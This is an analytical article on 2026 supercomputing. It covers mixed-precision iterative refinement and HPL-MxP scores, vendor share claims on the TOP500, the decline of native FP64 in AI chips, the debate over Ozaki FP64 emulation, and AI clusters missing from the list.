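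The equations 3x + y = 1 and x + 4y = 1 have the solution x = 3/11 and y = 2/11. Suppose the low-precision arithmetic keeps only two significant digits. Elimination subtracts 0.33 times the first equation from the second, which leaves 3.7y = 0.67 after rounding. So y = 0.18, and the first equation then gives x = 0.27. With these values, both left-hand sides, computed accurately, equal 0.99 instead of 1, so both residuals are 0.01. Solving again with 0.01 on the right, and reusing the rounded 0.33 and 3.7, gives corrections of 0.0027 to x and 0.0018 to y.

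| Corrections made | x | y | Residual of each equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.2727 | 0.1818 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.272727 | 0.181818 | 0.000001 |

Each round adds two correct digits, so seven corrections would give about the 16 digits of FP64. But the residual has to be computed accurately. After the first correction the left-hand sides equal 0.9999, which two-digit arithmetic would round to 1, so the residual would appear to be zero and the corrections would stop.

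The corrections require little arithmetic. Factorising takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and each round of refinement takes about 4n². For a matrix as large as the one in El Capitan's HPL run, one round needs about one four-millionth as many operations as the factorisation. Its share of the running time is larger, because it reads a lot of data for each operation.

HPL-MxP, which began in 2019 as HPL-AI, times this kind of calculation. It finds the corrections with GMRES, a more robust method, and the final answer must be as accurate as an FP64 solution. The score is the number of operations an ordinary solution would take, divided by the total time. TOP500 gives these results for June 2026, in exaflop/s.

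| System | Main processors | HPL | HPL-MxP | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| Aurora | Intel GPU Max | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | LX2 (CPU only) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | NVIDIA GH200 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| CHIE-4 | NVIDIA B200 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |
| Fugaku | A64FX (CPU only) | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

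El Capitan's speedup uses an older HPL score. With its current score of 1.809 exaflop/s, the speedup would be 9.2. The two CPU-only machines have the smallest speedups, close to four, as expected from units that fit four 16-bit numbers into the space of one 64-bit number. CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank, has the largest. It has about a thirteenth of El Capitan's HPL speed but a fifth of its HPL-MxP speed. A high speedup isn't necessarily good, since a chip can achieve one by being slow in FP64.

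The benchmark also overstates how well the method works in general, because its matrix is unusually easy. Each diagonal entry is larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined, so the program can skip the row swaps that HPL needs, and refinement converges quickly. In general, convergence depends on the matrix's condition number, which measures how much the equations can magnify small errors. Each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly the condition number times the rounding error of the low-precision arithmetic. The example above has a condition number of about 2, so its error shrinks a hundredfold per round. FP16's rounding error is about 1/2,000, so with a condition number of 1,000 each round might only halve the error, and with one well above 2,000 the corrections may never converge.

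Carson and Higham (2018), in *Accelerating the Solution of Linear Systems by Iterative Refinement in Three Precisions*, worked out which matrices can be solved to FP32 accuracy using FP16 factors. Plain refinement works for condition numbers up to about 10^4. GMRES raises the limit to about 10^8, but it may converge slowly. Numbers above 65,504 also overflow in FP16, so a program may have to rescale its matrix first. The same year, Haidar and colleagues tested V100s on a wider range of matrices than HPL-MxP uses. They got FP64 solutions up to four times as fast as with an ordinary solver, a much smaller gain than the 16-fold ratio between the chip's peak FP16 and FP64 speeds.

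It is uncertain how many scientific codes use such methods ("not clear at all", according to The Next Platform). There are some prominent examples. Abdulah and colleagues (2024) built a statistical emulator of climate models that factorises very large dense matrices, keeping the most important blocks in FP64 and others in lower precision. It reached 0.976 exaflop/s on Frontier. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved its forecast model largely to FP32 in 2021, without any refinement step. But a weather model works mostly on sparse data, so it benefits from shorter numbers because there are fewer bytes to move, and it makes little use of tensor cores. HPL-MxP is therefore a fair guide to what dense solvers could gain on well-behaved problems, but a poor guide to what most other simulations could gain.

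### NVIDIA's share of the list

In June 2026 NVIDIA announced that its technology ran 81 percent of the TOP500, or just over 400 systems. The company counted any machine with its GPUs, CPUs or networking. Its networking was in 376 systems, its GPUs in 238 and its Grace CPU in 26. About 167 of the systems it counted therefore had no NVIDIA GPU. Most of the networking business came from Mellanox, an InfiniBand maker that NVIDIA bought in 2020. Summit had a Mellanox network in 2018 (eWeek, 2018), but that network would not have counted as an NVIDIA product then.

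AMD (2026) counts systems in much the same way. Its 191 systems include every machine with an AMD CPU, while TOP500 found AMD's Instinct accelerators in only 32. The two companies' totals overlap considerably. AMD lists Otus and Capella, two German machines with AMD CPUs, among its successes in energy efficiency, and NVIDIA lists them too because their GPUs are NVIDIA H100s. The French system AMD Ouranos has AMD accelerators and InfiniBand networking, so it appears to be the ninth machine NVIDIA counts when it claims nine of the ten most efficient systems. NVIDIA claimed nearly 90 percent of the systems new to the June list, and Tarre (2026) reports in *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift* that AMD claimed 41 percent.

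Counting only accelerators gives a clearer picture.

| Measure | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated systems, June 2026 (of 276) | 238 | 32 | – |
| Accelerated peak, whole list, November 2025 | 51.3% | 37.8% | 10.9% |
| Accelerated peak, 19 fastest systems, June 2026 | 33% | 52% | 14% |
| Top ten's combined Rmax, June 2026 | 20% | 43% | 10% |

NVIDIA's share of accelerated systems has hardly changed in eight years. eWeek reported that NVIDIA GPUs were in 96 of the 110 accelerated systems in June 2018, or 87 percent, and the share was 86 percent in June 2026. NVIDIA's lead is far smaller when measured by performance, and AMD is ahead at the top of the list.

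AMD's performance is concentrated in a few machines. The Next Platform's percentages for November 2025 correspond to about 9.8 exaflop/s of peak for NVIDIA and 7.2 for AMD. El Capitan and Frontier supplied 4.9 of AMD's 7.2. Intel depended even more on one system, Aurora, which accounted for about 95 percent of its total. NVIDIA's largest machine, JUPITER Booster, supplied only an eighth of NVIDIA's total. One government contract can therefore change the vendors' ranking. When El Capitan entered the list in November 2024, The Next Platform reported that AMD had more compute on the list than NVIDIA. A year later, NVIDIA was ahead again.

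For June 2026, Morgan called NVIDIA and AMD "neck and neck" in HPC. NVIDIA probably still led on the whole list, since adding HPC7, Eni's new machine, to AMD's November total brings it to only about 8.1 exaflop/s. Morgan usually leaves out the many machines at cloud and telecoms companies, which he considers irrelevant to HPC, and excluding them would favour AMD. Among the 19 fastest systems in the data from Meuer and colleagues, the six with AMD accelerators have a combined peak of 7.2 exaflop/s, compared with 4.6 exaflop/s for the ten with NVIDIA accelerators.

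Software probably explains part of this pattern. A national laboratory spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a machine can also pay people to adapt its codes, and AMD's programming system, HIP, is similar enough to CUDA that tools can translate much of the code. A university with a small cluster and dozens of research groups has more reason to buy GPUs that already run its users' programs. Price and supply also matter, and the list's data can't separate their effects from those of software.

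The November 2026 edition probably did not change the balance much, since it had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and no change in the top ten (TOP500, 2026). The main AMD newcomer was again a large government machine, Lux, which entered at number 14. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes Lux as the first of two systems in a $1 billion deal with the US Department of Energy.

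Because entry to the list is voluntary, these shares may understate NVIDIA's position. In 2018 Buck said more than half of the Tesla GPUs NVIDIA sold for HPC, AI and data analytics went to customers who never entered the ranking.

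## Are the machines built for AI and for science becoming different again?

From the V100 of 2017 to the H100 of 2022, each new NVIDIA data-centre GPU was faster at both FP64 and low-precision arithmetic, so laboratories and AI companies had good reason to want the same chip. Since then, the speeds of the two kinds of arithmetic have diverged. The table gives the makers' peak rates for dense matrices, in teraflop/s per chip. Native FP64 means FP64 arithmetic that the hardware does directly.

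| Chip | Year | Native FP64 | Shortest floating-point format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 125 (16-bit) | 16 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 (16-bit) | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 67 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 30 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 40 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 225 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 1.3 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 11,500 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 1,060 |
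| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 95.7 | 383 (16-bit) | 4 |
| AMD MI300A | 2023 | 122.6 | 1,961 (8-bit) | 16 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 78.6 | 10,100 (4-bit) | 128 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 5 | 40,000 (4-bit) | 8,000 |
| AMD MI430X | 2026 | up to 200 | – | – |

The FP64 rate of NVIDIA's GPUs peaked with the H100. The B200 has two large silicon dies to the H100's one, and its FP64 rate per die is about 70 percent lower. The B300 has almost no FP64 capability. Rubin recovers to 33 teraflop/s, which TechBriefly (2026) notes is one less than the H100's rate. That comparison uses the H100's ordinary arithmetic units, and the H100's tensor cores run FP64 twice as fast.

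AMD's FP64 rate rose until the MI300A and fell with the MI355X, and its later chips differ widely. Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built* reports up to 200 teraflop/s for the MI430X, while its counterpart for AI, the MI455X, has 5 teraflop/s.

The reason to drop FP64 is to save chip space that an AI company would pay for but never use. If a multiplier's area grows with the square of its significant bits, one FP64 multiplier takes as much space as about 700 FP4 multipliers.

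AI buyers want fast memory, which also benefits most simulations. Rubin's memory supplies 22 terabytes a second, about 6.5 times as much as the H100's. A sparse-matrix code limited by memory speed could therefore run several times faster on Rubin, even though FP64 arithmetic has not improved. On the B300, FP64 arithmetic can be too slow for such a code to make full use of the memory. The chip can do only about 0.16 FP64 operations for every byte its memory supplies, and multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector can require up to 0.25.

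### Building FP64 out of shorter numbers

NVIDIA uses emulation to make up for the missing hardware. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, takes four steps to build one FP64 matrix multiplication out of many low-precision ones.

1. Multiply each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, so that the entries become large whole numbers.
2. Cut every number into short slices, which gives several matrices of small integers in place of each original.
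3. Multiply the slice matrices on the low-precision units. With 8-bit integers and a 32-bit running total, the hardware can add up about 130,000 products without any rounding.
4. Give each result its proper scale, add the results together and undo the scaling from the first step.

Suppose the hardware can multiply only two-digit numbers, and the task is 1234 × 4321 + 5678 × 8765. Each number is split into two slices, giving 12 and 34, 43 and 21, 56 and 78, and 87 and 65.

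| Slices | Calculation | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High × high | 12×43 + 56×87 | 5,388 | 10,000 |
| High × low | 12×21 + 56×65 | 3,892 | 100 |
| Low × high | 34×43 + 78×87 | 8,248 | 100 |
| Low × low | 34×21 + 78×65 | 5,784 | 1 |

Adding the scaled results gives 55,099,784, the exact answer. Leaving out the last row would change the answer by about 0.01 percent, so a program can skip the smallest products if it needs less accuracy. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits and an 8-bit slice carries about seven of them, so full accuracy takes seven or eight slices. Splitting each of the two numbers into eight slices makes 64 pairs, of which about 36 are large enough to matter.

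A newer version, Ozaki II, needs fewer multiplications because it stores remainders instead of slices. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, it could divide both by 7, 8 and 9 and keep the remainders: 3, 1 and 8 for 17, and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing each product by the same divisor again leaves 6, 7 and 4. The only number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) with those remainders is 391, the correct product. Each divisor needs one matrix multiplication, and FP64 accuracy takes about 16 divisors with 8-bit integers.

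The speedup from emulation depends heavily on how fast the chip's native FP64 hardware is. NVIDIA (2026) measured 175 teraflop/s for emulated multiplication on Rubin, 5.5 times the native rate, and 147 teraflop/s on the GB200 (which contains B200-class GPUs), 3.9 times the native rate. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) reports speeds up to 83 times the native rate on the B300, using 4-bit arithmetic. That multiple is so large mostly because the B300's native FP64 rate is only 1.3 teraflop/s. Multiplying it by 83 gives about 108 teraflop/s, less than either of NVIDIA's results.

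Whole programs speed up less than the multiplications alone. In NVIDIA's test of a quantum chemistry method, emulation made the complete calculation twice as fast on Rubin and 1.4 times as fast on the GB200. If its multiplications sped up by the full 5.5 times on Rubin, they must have taken about 60 percent of the original running time.

### The dispute over emulation

NVIDIA argues that many simulations, from chemistry to materials science, spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications, and that its library speeds these up without changes to the program. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) argues that emulation saves silicon area but makes software more complex, and he expects AI to take over more of the programming. He accepts that specialists still have to check the error bounds on data from real applications.

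AMD, which has a competing chip to sell, disagrees. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports that the company used the SC26 supercomputing conference in November to promote the MI430X and criticise emulation. AMD researchers Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) make the technical case in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. They profiled 47 workloads from eleven applications and benchmarks, and estimated that large dense matrix multiplication dominates less than 10 percent of the HPC ecosystem.

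That figure is plausible but rough. The eleven programs are a selection, and the figure is a share of workloads rather than of machine time. A few chemistry codes could use a large part of a supercomputer's hours.

The same researchers argue that cutting FP64 would hurt many programs that now wait mainly for memory. Of the 131 routines they plotted, they project that about 50 would become limited by arithmetic on Rubin, and about 100 on AMD's own MI455X. The MI355X they tested has 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, so Rubin should still be faster than it for any routine that does fewer than about four operations per byte, including some that Rubin's arithmetic would limit. For the MI455X the break-even point is only about 0.6 operations per byte, so the objection is much stronger for that chip.

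Emulation also needs large matrices to run faster than native FP64, and it needs spare memory. On the MI355X and B200, the 8-bit integer version was faster only for matrices at least 4,096 numbers wide. At a width of 40,960, the two inputs and the result take up 37.5 gigabytes, and the emulated calculation needed about 120. On the GB300, which has B300-class GPUs, the integer version was slower than the B200's native FP64 at every size.

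Accuracy is good in ordinary cases. With enough divisors, Świrydowicz and colleagues got results close to native FP64 even for matrices that greatly magnify small errors. But the Ozaki scheme can lose accuracy when one row or column mixes very large and very small numbers, because it uses one scale for the whole row or column, while FP64 stores a separate exponent for every number. If a row contains 1234 and 0.5678 and the scale keeps only the four digits before the decimal point, 0.5678 becomes zero. The resulting error could be large if that number should have been multiplied by a huge number in the other matrix.

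The AMD researchers tested this by multiplying the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and dividing the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer every time, but the emulated answer lost accuracy as the range of powers widened. Once the powers ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴, even the magnitude of the result was wrong.

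8-bit integers also cannot represent infinity or "not a number", two special values that programs use to catch errors. NVIDIA's library checks for these values and for a wide spread of exponents. It adds slices where necessary and falls back to native FP64 if that is not enough. This resolves much of the accuracy objection on Rubin, but on a B300 the fallback runs at only 1.3 teraflop/s.

*Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that emulated results can also differ from native ones in their last digits. This complicates validation for laboratories that compare a code's output with earlier runs, although repeating the same emulated calculation can still give identical results.

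The hardware for emulation is changing too. The B300 has very slow 8-bit integer units as well as slow FP64, so Mazumder and colleagues worked on versions of emulation that use 4-, 6- and 8-bit floating-point numbers. But Rubin has a new number format that speeds up the Ozaki scheme. NVIDIA is therefore still adding some hardware that helps scientists, though much less than full FP64 units would require.

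None of this can currently raise a machine's rank, because TOP500 bars emulation with integers. *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes an emulation mode in the company's version of HPL that uses 8-bit integers, so results from that mode don't qualify. The rule does not mention emulation with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the requirement for FP64 operations seems to exclude that too.

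The rule puts Rubin at a disadvantage. A machine with as many Rubin GPUs as JUPITER Booster has GH200 chips would get a native peak of about 0.78 exaflop/s from them, less than JUPITER's measured score of 1.000 exaflop/s. The newer machine would rank lower on the list, even if it ran most scientific codes faster.

### AI clusters outside the list

The TOP500 already misses most AI computing because many owners never submit their systems. According to Feldman, many of NVIDIA's customers stayed out in 2018, some because they did not care about the ranking and others because they did not want competitors to know what they were buying.

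Running HPL also costs money. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes it as a distraction for private clusters. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, each hour of testing on 200,000 GPUs uses $400,000 of computing time, and a good score usually takes several attempts.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to fill the gap. Its study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, drawn from news reports, company announcements, benchmark results and the TOP500. For TOP500 entries, the researchers calculated the number of chips from the number of accelerator cores. JUPITER Booster, for example, has 3,106,752 accelerator cores and 132 per GPU, which gives 23,536 GPUs. They checked the method against machines whose chip counts they knew.

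The study found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Companies owned about 40 percent of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. It needed 300 megawatts of power, ten times as much as El Capitan. The researchers estimated that they had captured only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so the ownership shares could be quite inaccurate.

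Colossus and El Capitan show why numerical precision matters in such comparisons. The figures below are theoretical peaks in exaflop/s and assume that all of Colossus's chips are H100s.

| Arithmetic | Colossus | El Capitan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 16-bit | 198 | 44 | 4.5 |
| 8-bit | 396 | 88 | 4.5 |

El Capitan's FP64 figure is about twice its Rpeak on the TOP500, which appears to count the chip's ordinary arithmetic units but not its faster matrix units. Colossus's figures are two to five times El Capitan's in every row. Comparing Colossus's 8-bit peak with El Capitan's HPL score of 1.809 exaflop/s would give a misleading ratio of 219.

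An 8-bit operation does far less work than an FP64 one. In large matrix multiplications, Ozaki II uses roughly sixteen 8-bit operations to replace one FP64 operation, before overheads. Most other calculations have no such conversion ratio.

Colossus would probably have led the TOP500 easily. Microsoft's Eagle, which has H100s and is seventh on the list, gets about 39 teraflop/s from each GPU on HPL. At that rate, Colossus's 200,000 GPUs would score 7.8 exaflop/s, more than four times El Capitan's result, although a network that large might slow them down.

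According to newer Epoch AI figures reported by 翁, the world's installed AI computing capacity is more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

The TOP500's share of this is probably around 2 percent. Accelerated systems on the November 2025 list had a combined FP64 peak of 19.1 exaflop/s, and most of their chips are 8 to 16 times as fast at 16 bits. At 16 times, their combined 16-bit peak would be about 300 exaflop/s, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. Doubling that to allow for newer chips and a year's growth would raise the share to only about 4 percent.

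### Low turnover in November 2026

The newest list has 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500 (2026). The total performance of all 500 systems rose 4.4 percent in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, an annual rate of about 9 percent, compared with an average of 39 percent a year since June 2018. One slow edition is weak evidence because a single exascale machine can add 5 percent or more to the total, but The Next Platform had already called the November 2025 list the weakest for new machines since it began tracking them in June 2024.

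One explanation, which Shilov (2026) gives in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, is that AI companies are taking the hardware. The list's organisers think that growth has moved to "AI factories". They also see a move from capability systems, which are built to solve the largest single problems, to capacity systems, which run many jobs at once. The explanation is reasonable, because laboratories and AI companies compete for the same chips and memory. But we can't tell from the number of new entries whether a laboratory was outbid, lacked the money, or bought a machine and never submitted it.

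Procurement cycles probably account for some of the drop. The American exascale machines entered the list between 2022 and 2024, and national laboratories usually keep such machines for five years or more. A laboratory that needs FP64 also had a good reason to wait in 2026, because the MI430X was coming. Tight public budgets would have the same effect, but the list has no funding data.

The chips themselves may add to the decline. A machine needed 2.857 petaflop/s to enter the November list. Reaching that speed at peak FP64 would take about 43 H100s, but around 2,200 B300s. A company could build a substantial AI cluster from B300s that was too slow in FP64 to qualify.

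The new entries nevertheless include machines that suit both uses. HANGANG, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, entered at number 12 with 342.6 petaflop/s and came eighth on HPCG. It uses NVIDIA's GH200, whose GPU belongs to the H100 generation, so it has more FP64 performance per chip than a newer B200 system would. Karasev points out another newcomer, China Telecom's CTyun HPC, a cloud platform with Chinese-made Hygon CPUs and MetaX accelerators.

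Lux, the AMD machine at number 14, uses the MI355X, which is fast at 4-bit arithmetic but also has more native FP64 than any NVIDIA GPU. Discovery, the second machine in AMD's deal with the US Department of Energy, is due to use the MI430X. AMD is promoting that chip for both AI and simulation, so a laboratory that chooses it for FP64 can also train models on the same machine.
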